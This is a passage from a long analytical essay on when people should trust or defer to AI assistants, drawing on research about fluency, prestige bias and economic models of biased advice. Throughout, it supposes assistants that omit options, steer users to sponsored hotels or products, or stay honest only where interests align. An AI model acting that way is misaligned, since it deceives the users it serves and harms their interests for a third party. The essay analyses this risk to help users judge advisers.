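Nobody can investigate every question to the end, so people need some way to decide that they have thought enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that they often go by feeling, and keep investigating while they are confused but stop once they have a sense of clarity. He does not regard this as laziness, because people with limited time need such a shortcut.

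This shortcut can fail because a person can feel that she understands something when she does not, and if she stops thinking at that point, she will not find her mistake. Anyone who can produce the feeling can therefore get her to stop before she finds the flaw in what she has been told. Nguyen explains that real understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see how they connect and explain them to others. A manipulator creates the same sense of ease with simple categories and ready explanations. Because he does not have to get things right, he has an advantage over an honest teacher and can focus on making his account look good until people stop examining it.

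Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and numerical scores such as the Human Development Index, which reduces the quality of life in a country to one number. His argument also applies to an assistant that lists three flights in a neat table, compares their prices and durations, and names the best. Every figure may be correct, and the traveller may understand the comparison perfectly, but the table makes the question feel settled, so she does not ask about a fourth flight that the assistant left out.

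On this account, the harm can occur without anyone intending it. Nguyen gives the analogy of a baker who only wants to make good pastries, but whose excellent shop is a bad place for someone trying to eat healthily. Similarly, a developer that trains its assistant to give satisfying answers could produce answers that lead users to stop inquiring too early. A developer with a sponsor would have a reason to do this on purpose.

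Nguyen presents the link between clarity and ending an inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raise confidence fits this hypothesis, but they measured what people believed and did not let them investigate further. Anthropic's finding of a small drop in fact-checking when work looked finished is more relevant. Nguyen also concedes that ease of reading alone may not stop an important inquiry, and he thinks a full imitation of understanding is more likely to.

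### What fluency can still reveal

Fluent text may still deserve belief, because models have become more accurate as well as more fluent. Reber and Unkelbach's condition supports this view. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, most of its easily read statements are true, and a user who believes them will seldom be wrong.

Fluency can also help readers tell a strong model from a weak one. Suppose half the answers someone reads come from a strong model that is always fluent and right 95% of the time. The other half come from a weak model that is fluent half the time and right 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is fluent. A fluent answer is then right 83% of the time and a clumsy one 60%, so it makes sense to prefer the fluent one. But if the weak model learns to write fluently without becoming more accurate, a fluent answer is right only about 78% of the time, which is the average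 for the two models. GPT-3.5 already came close to this in Steyvers and colleagues' study, where it wrote smooth explanations but answered only about half of the questions correctly.

Fluency is least useful as a sign of competence when a user most needs help, in deciding which of an assistant's answers to check. If the assistant writes its right and wrong answers equally well, its fluency can't help her tell them apart. She would do better to find out how often it has been right on questions like hers, since that record is what justifies trusting it.

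A more accurate assistant may even make it harder to unlearn the habit of taking fluency for competence. Unkelbach reversed the habit in an experiment by giving people practice with a different link between ease and truth. Nguyen points out that such correction depends on visible mistakes, such as a bridge falling down. An assistant that is usually right gives its users few mistakes to learn from, and they may never discover some of those, particularly on matters of taste or value.

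Fluency is a much poorer guide to loyalty than to competence. It was informative about competence in the example with 100 writers because incompetent writers found it hard to write well, but disloyal advisers don't have that difficulty. An airline's copywriter can describe a flight as clearly as an honest travel agent can. If 90% of loyal advisers and 90% of disloyal ones write fluently, a fluent recommendation doesn't change the chance that the adviser is loyal. The traveller may reasonably conclude from a well-written answer that her assistant can compare flights, but not that it compared them for her benefit.

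## How prestige and visible success earn trust

Before the traveller reads any advice, she knows that her colleagues use the assistant, that its maker is famous, and that the latest models reportedly prove theorems. Long before AI assistants existed, people judged human advisers in the same way, by their results and their standing with others.

### Copying the successful and the admired

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) proposes an explanation for why people look up to the skilled. Someone who learns to hunt from the best hunter in camp will eat better than someone who copies a neighbour at random, so natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful and copy them. Researchers call this tendency success bias. Learners also gained from spending time near a good hunter, so they began to flatter and help him in return for his company. Once many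 people did this, a newcomer could start by learning from whoever the others listened to, instead of working out for herself who hunted well. Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others already attend to, admire or copy.

The theory covers only deference that people give freely. People also defer to a man who can hurt them, which Henrich and Gil-White call dominance, but a newcomer can't tell from the size of that man's following whether he hunts well.

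Prestige is most useful where success is hard to see. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of research on the theory, gives the example of hunting large, scattered game, where a hunter's catch depends heavily on luck. It is also hard to tell whether a good hunter succeeds because of his bow, his tracking or how well he sleeps, so a learner may do best to copy most of what he does, including carrying a lucky charm. Henrich and Gil-White therefore expected prestigious people to have influence outside their own field, as actors and athletes seem to.

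Jiménez and Mesoudi divide the signs of prestige into two kinds. First-order cues are features of the person, such as age, confidence, a suit or a doctor's title. Second-order cues are how others treat that person, such as how much attention they pay and how often they copy them. Anyone can act confident, and some first-order cues only work in certain groups, as a suit won't impress punk rockers. Other people's attention is harder to fake, and it changes as they learn more.

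Attention can also build up around someone for no good reason. In *Formalising prestige bias*, Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024) simulated groups of 100 agents who repeatedly chose someone to copy and adopted that agent's choice between two equally good behaviours. The chance of choosing an agent with prestige *v* was proportional to *v*^ξ, where ξ sets the strength of the bias. In the first-order version, ten agents had a fixed prestige of 10 and the other ninety had 1. With ξ = 1, each of the ten would be copied 10/190 of the time, or about 5%.

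In the second-order version, all the agents started equal, and an agent's prestige was the number of times others had already chosen it. Prestige soon became concentrated in a few agents, although none of them was better at anything. When agents often changed their behaviour at random, the first-order groups rarely settled on one behaviour, while the second-order groups settled but sometimes switched almost entirely in a single step. When random changes were rare, the two versions switched about equally often. Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to how unequal prestige became. They admit that their second-order model concentrates prestige more than is realistic, but the model shows that a large following can grow out of chance.

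### Experiments on prestige

Prestige is a useful guide only if prestigious people are more skilled, and Jiménez and Mesoudi found the evidence too mixed to settle whether they are. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters had better aim, drew stronger bows and knew more animal calls. But in a study of the Tsimane in Bolivia, prestige was unrelated to knowledge of medicinal plants. The researchers had asked villagers to name important men, and most of the men they named held formal posts, so the answers may have reflected power rather than prestige. In other studies, researchers asked people who was knowledgeable but didn't test the knowledge, so the results can't show whether anyone deserved the reputation.

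An online quiz gives clearer evidence of how people use prestige. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) put 269 people into groups of up to ten to answer 100 questions on geography, art, languages and weights. Players could copy another player's answer instead of giving their own. In the first round, some groups saw the other players' scores when copying, and control groups saw only random ID numbers. In the second round, players could also look up how often others had copied each person.

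In groups where the earlier copying had followed scores, players who wanted help looked up the copying counts about 96% of the time and the ID numbers the rest of the time, according to the researchers' model. In other groups, players could choose between the counts and the scores, and they looked up the counts only about 3% of the time. Players used popularity as a stand-in for success and dropped it when they could see success directly. Players in the control groups chose the counts an estimated 83% of the time even though their counts were meaningless, but this estimate is so uncertain that they may have had no real preference.

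The three best players in the experiment were all in control groups. They didn't gain prestige because nobody could see their scores, and others copied them only two, three and five times.

People in such experiments usually copy less than would benefit them, according to a contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club*. Players in the quiz copied on only 9% to 15% of second-round questions, whereas participants in Shaw and Nave's laboratory consulted their chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Players in a pilot of the quiz were also reluctant to "copy" because it sounded like cheating, a concern that people asking a machine may not share.

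In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) used a later quiz with 397 people to test whether prestige carries over from one subject to another. About 95% of the time, players chose to see how often others had copied someone on the same topic rather than on a different one. When the only alternative was a random ID number, they chose to see prestige from the different topic about 89% of the time. But they then copied on only 7% of questions, compared with 14% to 20% in the other groups, so they seem to have known that the cue was weak. In an earlier experiment, three- and four-year-olds followed a prestigious adult's preferences only in the domain where they had seen others pay attention to her.

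It is unclear whether these results reveal a special instinct. Scott-Phillips (2022) questions whether humans evolved particular rules for learning from others, since people can be prone to do something without having evolved to do it. The quiz players could have reasoned that a much-copied person probably had a high score. Prestige may also matter little when people can judge for themselves. In one study that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, people liked quotations no better when they were attributed to Vincent van Gogh than when they were attributed to an invented Winston Perkins. If people use prestige because they have worked out that it is informative, they may stop relying on a particular cue when they learn that it is uninformative, whereas an ingrained habit would be harder to change.

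### The cues around an assistant

An assistant's most visible successes are its scores on benchmarks (standard tests) and its research results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture, open since the late 1970s, about how hard certain calculations are. Specialists who follow a proof see the success directly, but most people hear of it only because specialists are impressed, so they see something closer to prestige than to success.

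A brand can attract trust from people who have never used the product. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Of those who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% placed it among their three most trusted platforms. The figure was 60% for Gemini and 41% for Claude. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because choosing three of the eight platforms at random would include each one 37.5% of the time.

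Among Claude's users, the figure was 76%. Zou concludes that smaller brands have to earn trust through use, while ChatGPT and Gemini benefit from the fame of OpenAI and Google. But people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. ChatGPT's users also rated it 24 points higher than non-users did, so its reputation doesn't explain all the trust it receives.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether an answer's apparent popularity affects trust in it. They showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Beside some answers, they displayed the percentage of users who had supposedly found them helpful. They drew each percentage at random from either a high range (65% to 95%) or a low one (5% to 35%). High percentages raised trust in the answer and low ones reduced it, although the numbers were unrelated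 to its quality.

Links to sources also raised trust equally, whether or not the links were valid. An answer can thus gain trust from the prestige of publications that don't support it. People trusted the same information less when it appeared as AI output than when it appeared as ordinary search results, so coming from AI did not in itself give an answer prestige. Li and Aral measured how much people said they trusted an answer and whether they would share it, but not whether they acted on it.

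None of this isolates the effect of a brand or a track record. To do that, researchers would have to give people identical answers under the names of ChatGPT, Gemini and an unknown start-up, or describe the same model's past results differently to different people. Such experiments seem scarce. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, describes earlier research as mostly about accuracy, explanations and perceived trustworthiness. Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to testing track records, but it combined feedback with payment. The case that prestige earns trust for assistants therefore rests on one experiment with popularity figures, one survey, and an analogy with how people choose other people to learn from.

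### From mathematics to shopping

Suppose the traveller has read about the proof and concludes that her assistant must be good at finding flights. That conclusion has some basis, at least for people. In the 2021 quiz, players' scores on two different topics correlated at 0.29 to 0.55, so one score accounted for roughly 8% to 30% of the variation in the other. Scores on the same topic in the two rounds correlated at 0.47 to 0.71, or 22% to 50% of the variation. First-round art scores even predicted second-round geography scores slightly better than first-round geography scores did.

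Brand and colleagues suggest that education or general intelligence may explain why people who do well on one topic tend to do well on others. A language model's strengths may not be related in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from what a model gets right or wrong to where else it might succeed. They found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people's expectations didn't match the models' strengths. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the mismatch may be smaller now.

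Some users choose an assistant to suit the task. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. Four in five users had tried more than one platform, but only about 43% deliberately used different platforms for different kinds of task. Most users therefore take their shopping and health questions to the same assistant as everything else, whatever first led them to trust it.

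A proof is even weaker evidence of an assistant's loyalty to its users. The developer wants a correct proof as much as the mathematicians do, and no sponsor gains if VP ≠ VNP turns out to be false, so the task can't show how the assistant behaves when the developer's interests differ from the user's. Those interests often differ when the user is shopping. A model that can settle a conjecture after nearly fifty years can certainly compare two fares, but the same skill would help it argue persuasively for a sponsor's flight.

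Someone seeking health advice might ask an AI assistant whether two drugs interact dangerously. That question has a factual answer, which a more capable model is more likely to get right, and success in other sciences may be mild evidence that it will. The same person might ask which of two equally effective brands of allergy tablet to buy. If one manufacturer pays the developer, the model's good record in pharmacology doesn't protect the user from a biased recommendation.

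### What made prestige a fairly safe guide

In 2009, Henrich argued that learners give more weight to what people teach when those people act on it at some risk or sacrifice to themselves. He called such actions credibility-enhancing displays. For example, a man who eats the mushroom he recommends gives better evidence that it is safe than one who only recommends it. Eating it shows that he believes his own advice, which makes deception less likely, though he could still be wrong.

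An assistant can't meet this condition, because it never has to spend the night in the airport or swallow the tablets. It is less clear whether its developer can meet it on the assistant's behalf. If the company's engineers write their own software with the model, they show real confidence in its code. But that is little evidence about its shopping advice, since an employee could rely on the model for coding while knowing that it favours sponsors on other questions. It would be a more relevant display if the company's executives booked their own holidays with the version their customers use.

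Learners could also watch the results of the person they copied. Users can do the same with an assistant's code and mathematics, since a program either runs or fails and a proof checker can verify each step. They mostly can't with recommendations, because a traveller sees the flight she took but not the one she could have had. Villagers could also compare notes about the same hunter, whereas each user gets a private answer to her own question, which makes a pattern across answers harder to see.

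People could also withdraw their deference. Fewer would be willing to help a hunter who lost his skill or abused his position. Users can likewise change assistants, but Zou points out that conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files make it harder to leave. How much this holds people back is disputable, since many have tried a second assistant. A bigger problem is that people leave over failures they notice, and they may never notice an assistant steering them discreetly.

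An assistant's user numbers may not show how many people freely chose to defer to it. In Zou's survey, for example, only 28% of users on paid Microsoft Copilot plans paid for the plan themselves, compared with 79% for ChatGPT. The rest got their plans from an employer or school, so a whole office using Copilot may reflect one purchasing department's decision. Similarly, the copying counts in the quiz's control groups were worthless because the people copying had never seen a score. If many users choose an assistant because others use it, their numbers add little independent evidence, and the second-order simulation suggests how a small early lead could grow.

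Generosity is the traditional cue that comes closest to showing loyalty. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe it as a sign of prestige that is especially hard to fake, because people can't easily give away what they don't have. A free assistant looks generous and does give people something valuable. But a company with wealthy investors can afford to give a service away for years, and if it earns money from sponsored recommendations, it also uses the free service to reach the people it steers.

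### Hanson's case against prestige

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people rely on prestige far too much, even where better evidence is available. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he observes that people show surprisingly little interest in track records, experiments, contracts that pay for results, and prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen and the prices show which outcome they consider likely. He thinks people want to associate with the prestigious and feel that asking for proof would spoil the relationship. They therefore let prestigious doctors, lawyers and teachers run their own fields, and these professionals run them in ways that look impressive but are less useful.

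In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that people overestimate how well they can read motives. They suspect greed in anyone paid by results, but not in a professional on a salary. If this is also true of assistants, users are too ready to trust a famous company that seems sincere, and should instead ask how its recommendations have turned out for other people. A service that earned a share of what it saved the traveller would look greedier than a free one, but its interests might be closer to hers.

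Hanson offers little direct evidence, as one of his readers complained. Another suggested a rival explanation, that people may reject a rule with better results because it permits something they consider morally wrong. The most useful test of his argument is the 2020 quiz, in which players overwhelmingly chose scores over popularity when both were available. Brand and colleagues point out that the scores were accurate, clearly labelled and free. This suggests that people often fall back on prestige because they lack good information about results, and would use it if they had it.

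However, the quiz doesn't refute Hanson. He thinks people are motivated by the enjoyment of associating with someone prestigious, which wasn't possible when players were identified only by numbers. An older experiment also fits his view better. Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi found in 2012 that people designing virtual arrowheads were influenced as much by made-up figures for how long others had looked at a design as by its score. Jiménez and Mesoudi caution that these participants used the viewing times for two rounds before they saw any scores, and may have kept relying on the times out of habit.

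Judging advisers by outcomes is also limited in practice, because someone has to define and measure the outcome. Whether a holiday suited the traveller is much harder to measure than the price of her flight. A service that earns a share of her savings would have a reason to send her on the cheapest flight, even if it meant a night in an airport.

In one respect, the AI market is already closer than medicine or law to what Hanson wants, because developers compete openly on test scores. But scores in mathematics or coding measure only competence. The traveller would need a different figure, such as how much more people paid after following the assistant's advice than the best available option would have cost them.

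## When it pays to defer to an adviser with different interests

The extra amount people pay when they follow an assistant means little unless it is compared with what they would lose by deciding alone. An adviser who knows a lot and distorts the truth slightly may still leave them better off than no adviser. Economists make this comparison with models of cheap talk, which is advice that costs nothing to give and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such advice can convey when the adviser and the listener want different things.

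### A biased hotel recommendation

Suppose the traveller needs a hotel in Lisbon, where rooms cost from $50 to $550 a night. The price that would suit her best, given what she would get for the money, is x, on a scale from 0 ($50) to 1 ($550). She knows only that every value of x is equally likely, while the adviser knows x exactly. She wants to book at x, but the adviser earns more on more expensive rooms and wants her to book at x + b. The bias b measures how far their interests diverge. At b = 0.1, the adviser wants her to spend $50 a night more than suits her. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the price she books and the price that side wants, so missing by $100 is four times as bad as missing by $50. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) uses the same assumptions to study financial advisers.

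Without advice, her best choice is to book at the middle of the range, $300. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width w, its average squared distance from the middle is w²/12. The range here has width 1, so her average loss from deciding alone is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If she defers completely, the adviser names x + b and she always misses by b. Her loss is b², which is 0.01 at b = 0.1. (For simplicity, the adviser may name prices slightly above $550.) Full deference beats no advice when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29, so she gains by deferring to any adviser who pushes her up by less than about $144 a night.

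Correcting for the bias doesn't help her, because an adviser who expects the correction will exaggerate more. If she subtracts the $50 the adviser usually adds, the adviser will add $100, and once she subtracts $100, the adviser will add $150, so exact figures become uninformative. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser can then credibly reveal only which of several intervals x lies in.

Take two intervals that meet at c. If the adviser says "below c", she books in the middle of the lower interval, at c/2. If the adviser says "above c", she books at (1 + c)/2. The adviser will report honestly only if the two bookings are equally attractive when x is exactly c. The adviser's favourite price is then c + b, so it must lie equally far from both:

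(c + b) − c/2 = (1 + c)/2 − (c + b), which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

At b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, or $200. An adviser who knows that $200 suits her would like her to pay $250, and the two possible bookings, $125 and $375, are each $125 away from that. Her average loss is the loss within each interval, weighted by how often x falls there:

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031.

A third interval won't fit. By the same reasoning, each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it, so the upper two would take up at least 0.4 + 0.8, which is more than the whole range.

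The table adds a strategy in which she follows the adviser but sets a limit on the price. The typical miss is the square root of the average loss, converted into dollars.

| What the traveller does at b = 0.1 | Average loss | Typical miss per night |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 0.083 | $144 |
| Allows for the adviser's motives | 0.031 | $88 |
| Follows every recommendation | 0.010 | $50 |
| Follows, but never pays more than $500 | 0.0087 | $47 |

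### Why following can beat second-guessing

The traveller who understands the adviser's motives does worse than the one who simply obeys, because an adviser has nothing to gain by being vague with a person who will follow the recommendation anyway. The obedient traveller gets everything the adviser knows, shifted upwards by a constant amount. The wary one avoids the shift but loses most of the information. With two intervals, her loss is b² + 1/48, which always exceeds the obedient traveller's loss of b². The ratio between the two losses grows as interests converge. At b = 0.01, the adviser can distinguish seven intervals, but the wary traveller still loses 0.0033, which is 33 times as much as the obedient one.

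*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that handing a decision to a better-informed agent beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. That condition matters for people who already know something. If the traveller has narrowed the right price to a range $150 wide, booking in the middle of it gives an expected loss of 0.3²/12, or 0.0075, and a $50 push is no longer worth accepting.

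Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A likely reason is that an adviser who can be overruled will shape proposals to get them accepted. This result concerns a well-informed adviser with different aims. An assistant can also make mistakes, such as booking the wrong month, so there is still a reason for it to ask for confirmation before it pays.

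A limit set in advance works better than a veto. Ottaviani, drawing on Bengt Holmström's 1977 work, shows that the best rule for the traveller is to let the adviser choose any price up to 1 − b, here $500. The limit applies only when the ideal price is above $450, and in those cases she would have picked $500 herself. With a suitable limit, she never does worse than she would alone, however large the bias. But she has to know the direction and rough size of the bias, or she may cap the price when the adviser is pushing her towards a hotel that is too cheap.

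But deference works in the model only if the traveller is committed to it. If she is free to adjust the advice, she gains by subtracting b from an honest x + b, and an adviser who foresees this goes back to being vague. Most users of AI assistants may be committed by habit, since people in the experiments with planted errors accepted most of the wrong answers they looked up.

Ottaviani also considers a mixed audience, in which a share p of users are wary and correct for the adviser's exaggeration, the rest take recommendations literally, and the adviser can't tell them apart. The adviser names x + b/(1 − p). If half the users are wary, the adviser exaggerates by $100 instead of $50. Wary users subtract this and lose nothing, while trusting users lose 0.04, four times as much as they would if everyone were trusting. Once about 65% of users are wary, the trusting ones would do better without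 advice. Teaching some people to be wary could therefore hurt those who remain trusting, though Ottaviani suspects that this may not hold if recommendations can't go beyond the top of the range. The result also depends on the adviser treating everyone alike, and an assistant that remembers its users might learn which of them push back.

### What the model leaves out

The adviser in the basic model never makes a mistake. Ottaviani instead supposes that the adviser's information is correct with probability t and is otherwise a random number from the same range. The expected loss from deferring is then (1 − t²)/12 + b², and deferring is better than having no advice when b is below 0.29 × t. The largest acceptable bias is 0.26 at t = 0.9 and 0.14 at t = 0.5. A more capable assistant is therefore worth following despite a larger bias. This also means a developer could increase the bias as its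 model improves and still leave users better off than they would be without advice.

Users seldom know an assistant's bias, b. Their expected loss from deferring is then the average of b², which depends on how much the bias varies as well as on its average. A constant bias of 0.25 gives a loss of 0.0625, so deferring is still better than having no advice. A bias that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5 has the same average but gives an expected loss of 0.125, which is worse than having no advice. Someone who thinks an assistant is probably honest but possibly very biased should therefore be more cautious than the average bias alone would suggest.

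The user may not know the direction of the bias either. One hotel chain might pay to promote luxury rooms and another to fill its hostels. Ottaviani examines an adviser who is equally likely to push up or down by b. In this case, ordinary conversation does slightly better than full deference. The user can't correct for a bias whose direction she doesn't know, so she takes moderate recommendations at face value, but treats any below b as b and any above 1 − b as 1 − b. At b = 0.1 her loss is 0.0087, the same as with the best price limit.

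A more serious omission is that bias may be concentrated where users can't check. Suppose an assistant is unbiased on four questions out of five and has a bias of 0.5 on the fifth. Deferring on everything gives an average loss of 0.05, which is still lower than the loss from deciding alone. But on the biased questions the loss is 0.25, three times what it would be without advice. A user who could tell which questions these were would defer only on the others and reduce her average loss to about 0.017. If she can check only the unbiased questions, she will find no bias and learn nothing about the rest.

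Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, created this kind of conflict in a laboratory. A manager had to choose among three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid her 120 and the worker 10, while the worker's favourite paid the reverse. Managers could ask the worker for advice or delegate the choice, and when delegating they could rule out some projects. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it when the two conflicted.

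We should therefore expect an adviser who misleads when it benefits them to have an honest record on matters where interests are shared. The researchers calculated that a manager who delegates should leave the worker free to choose if the chance of conflict is below 30%, exclude the option the worker would prefer in a conflict if the chance is between 30% and about 48%, and leave no choice if it is higher. Managers imposed tighter restrictions as conflict became more likely, but whether they asked for advice or delegated had no clear relationship with the chance of conflict. A traveller could similarly restrict an assistant by letting it check visa rules and timetables but choosing the hotel herself. The workers were human and had their own money at stake, so the results can't show how a commercial model behaves when a sponsor pays.

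The model also has only one user. If 1,000 travellers consult 1,000 different advisers, half of whom push their traveller's spending up by $50 a night and half down by $50, each traveller loses 0.01, but total spending on hotels hardly changes. If they all use one assistant that pushes everyone's spending up by $50, each still loses 0.01, and the hotels take an extra $50,000 a night. Deferring is as sensible for each traveller as before, but it is worse for the market, because hotels that don't pay lose guests whatever their quality, and a sponsor can buy all this influence in a single deal. Friends who compare recommendations also won't notice anything odd, because the assistant pushed them all in the same direction.

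Finally, the model holds the bias b fixed, but a developer can change it. Suppose b is 0.05 while a company is attracting users and 0.35 afterwards. In the early period, each decision to defer lowers the user's loss by about 0.081 compared with deciding alone. Later, each one raises it by about 0.039. About two later decisions cancel the gain from one early decision, so whether deferring benefits her overall depends on how soon she notices the change. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) point out in *Financial Advice* that when an industry changes its practices quickly, customers may be unaware of conflicts because they haven't had time to adjust their expectations.

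### What holds bias down

So far the size of the bias has simply been given. Inderst and Ottaviani derive it from what the adviser earns. Their adviser recommends product A or B, receives a commission f_A or f_B on the sale, and bears a cost ρ if the product turns out not to suit the customer. That cost might come from legal liability, a damaged reputation, a professional code or simple concern for the customer. If the adviser thinks that A is the better match with probability q, recommending A brings f_A − ρ(1 − q) and recommending B brings f_B − ρq. The two are equal at

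q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B)/2ρ,

and the adviser recommends A whenever q is above this cutoff.

Suppose hotel A pays $10 more than hotel B. If a bad recommendation costs the adviser $50, the cutoff is 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the payment changes the advice only when the hotels are almost equally suitable. If every value of q is equally likely, the share of unsuitable recommendations rises from 25% to 26%. But if a bad recommendation costs the adviser only $10, the cutoff falls to zero, so the adviser always recommends A and half of the recommendations are unsuitable. In the earlier calculation, steering the subscriber also broke even at an expected cost of about $10.

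Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* presents reputation, word of mouth and repeat business as restraints on advisers in practice. Doctors, for example, have an interest in sending patients to the specialist who can best treat them. These restraints depend on customers noticing bad advice, so they do little to stop an adviser from recommending a pleasant hotel that costs $50 too much.

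Reputation also restrains a company less when it needs money soon or expects to be sold, because it will not be around to suffer the loss of trust. And caring about reputation can make advice worse. Ottaviani mentions research in which advisers who want to appear competent distort their advice even though nobody pays them to.

The prospect of repeat business restrains a developer most when purchases are small and frequent. Someone who books a hotel every month has many chances to notice that the assistant's choices are expensive, and she can switch after a bad one. Someone choosing a mortgage or a pension may ask only once in ten years. Sponsors can also afford to pay much more for that recommendation, so the restraint is likely to be weakest where a mistake would cost the user most. The developer still risks losing a user who uses the assistant daily for other things, but only if she connects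 the bad mortgage with the assistant's advice.

Competition between sponsors can cancel out an adviser's bias. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011), two firms offer commissions to win an adviser's recommendation. If the firms are equally efficient, they pay the same commission, so the adviser has no financial reason to favour either product. The customer then gets the product that suits her better, even if the adviser cares little about her. Commissions are higher when the adviser cares less about the customer or when the payments are hidden. If one firm has lower costs, it can pay more, which steers customers towards the product that is cheaper to supply. Inderst and Ottaviani therefore warn that banning commissions or requiring advisers to disclose them can make the market less efficient.

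That protection works only if rival sellers can match each other's commissions. A small guesthouse may be unable to match a hotel chain's, and nobody pays a commission on staying with a friend. The main version of the model also assumes that the adviser always prefers a sale to no sale. Balanced commissions therefore don't protect a customer who would be better off buying neither product, which is fairly common when people ask an assistant what to buy.

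Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, explains how consulting a second adviser can in principle produce complete honesty. The user follows the advisers if they agree and does something they both dislike if they disagree, so neither gains by lying alone. For example, a traveller could decide to book through neither assistant if they name different prices. This scheme requires an outcome bad enough for both advisers, and the user punishes honest mistakes as harshly as lies. Lu (2017) studied several advisers whose observations might contain errors and found that the user again gets only partial information. The user does best to consult advisers whose biases are small and opposite.

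Averaging two assistants' figures removes the bias if one adds $50 and the other subtracts $50, but not if both add $50. Two assistants that draw on the same booking site, or that the same chain sponsors, are biased in the same direction, so their agreement may reassure the traveller without giving her much evidence.

Competition among developers should help too, since a company that takes no commissions can advertise that. But users have to believe the advertisement, and they can't easily check it. Companies may find it more profitable to compete on speed, price and pleasant answers, which users notice straight away.

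### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to a person's own reasons when she defers. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the view of Linda Zagzebski and others that a recognised authority's judgement should pre-empt, or replace, the reasons one already had. The main argument for this view is that if someone has a reliably more accurate track record than you, mixing your judgement into theirs will tend to make you wrong more often.

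Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a user on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 42% of the questions, and the assistant is right in 86% of those disagreements. The user is right 90% of the time if she always follows the assistant, but 75% of the time if she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

Lange applies the view to AI and rejects it. An authority may not have considered something the user knows, and people who replace their reasons with an authority's can become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authority. They may also accept a conclusion without understanding what supports it. Lange thinks AI makes these problems worse, because a system that usually performs well can seem infallible and doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. His alternative is the total evidence view, on which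 an AI's output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them.

On both views, the user in the example should follow the assistant when they disagree, because it is still right in 86% of those cases. The views differ on how confident she should be. If she adds her own judgement to the assistant's, she should be 93% confident when the two agree and 86% when they don't. If she replaces her judgement with the assistant's, she should be 90% confident either way. Keeping her own reasons is useful even when they don't change which answer she accepts, because she can check the answers she is less confident in first.

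Lange's practical rule is that a user should defer to an AI authority unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider. He thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one narrow task, have passed clinical tests and leave a doctor able to question odd results.

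The exception for bias applies only once the user has evidence of bias, and concentrated bias is hard to detect from the answers alone. Lange also lists freedom from social and economic pressure as an attraction of deferring to AI. A hospital's scanner software may be free of such pressure, but the developer of a commercial assistant may have sponsors. Lange's definition of authority, adopted from Christoph Jäger, is more helpful here because it requires an authority to be willing, as well as able, to help a person reach her goals in learning about the subject. An assistant that steers her towards a sponsor's hotel fails that condition on hotels, however much information it has about them.

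In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He proposed looking at the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to judge experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right. A novice can use most of these tests without fully understanding the subject, so they suit someone asking an assistant about mortgages.

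Several of the tests are less useful with a fluent assistant, because it can argue well for either hotel. Goldman warned that agreement among experts adds little if the others only repeat the first one's opinion, and the same applies to assistants that run on the same model. Ratings from independent testers are more useful, if the testers include questions where money is at stake. Track records are most useful when a novice can check the outcome later, as with Goldman's example of a predicted eclipse, and less useful when the recommended hotel was only $50 too expensive.

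That makes the test of interests more important than for an adviser whose results are visible. Goldman thinks that if one of two otherwise equally credible experts is clearly biased and there is no evidence that the other is, a novice is justified in trusting the second more. The traveller can apply this test without knowing anything about Lisbon by asking who earns money when she books, though a developer may refuse to answer or may not know what the operator earns. Manzini and colleagues describe the view that people should rely on assurances and guarantees instead of trust when they can't judge the other side's motives and the two sides' interests may conflict. An enforceable promise that the assistant earns nothing from hotel bookings would give the traveller better evidence of its loyalty than any number of good reasons for choosing a particular hotel.

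## What assistants do when a sponsor pays for recommendations

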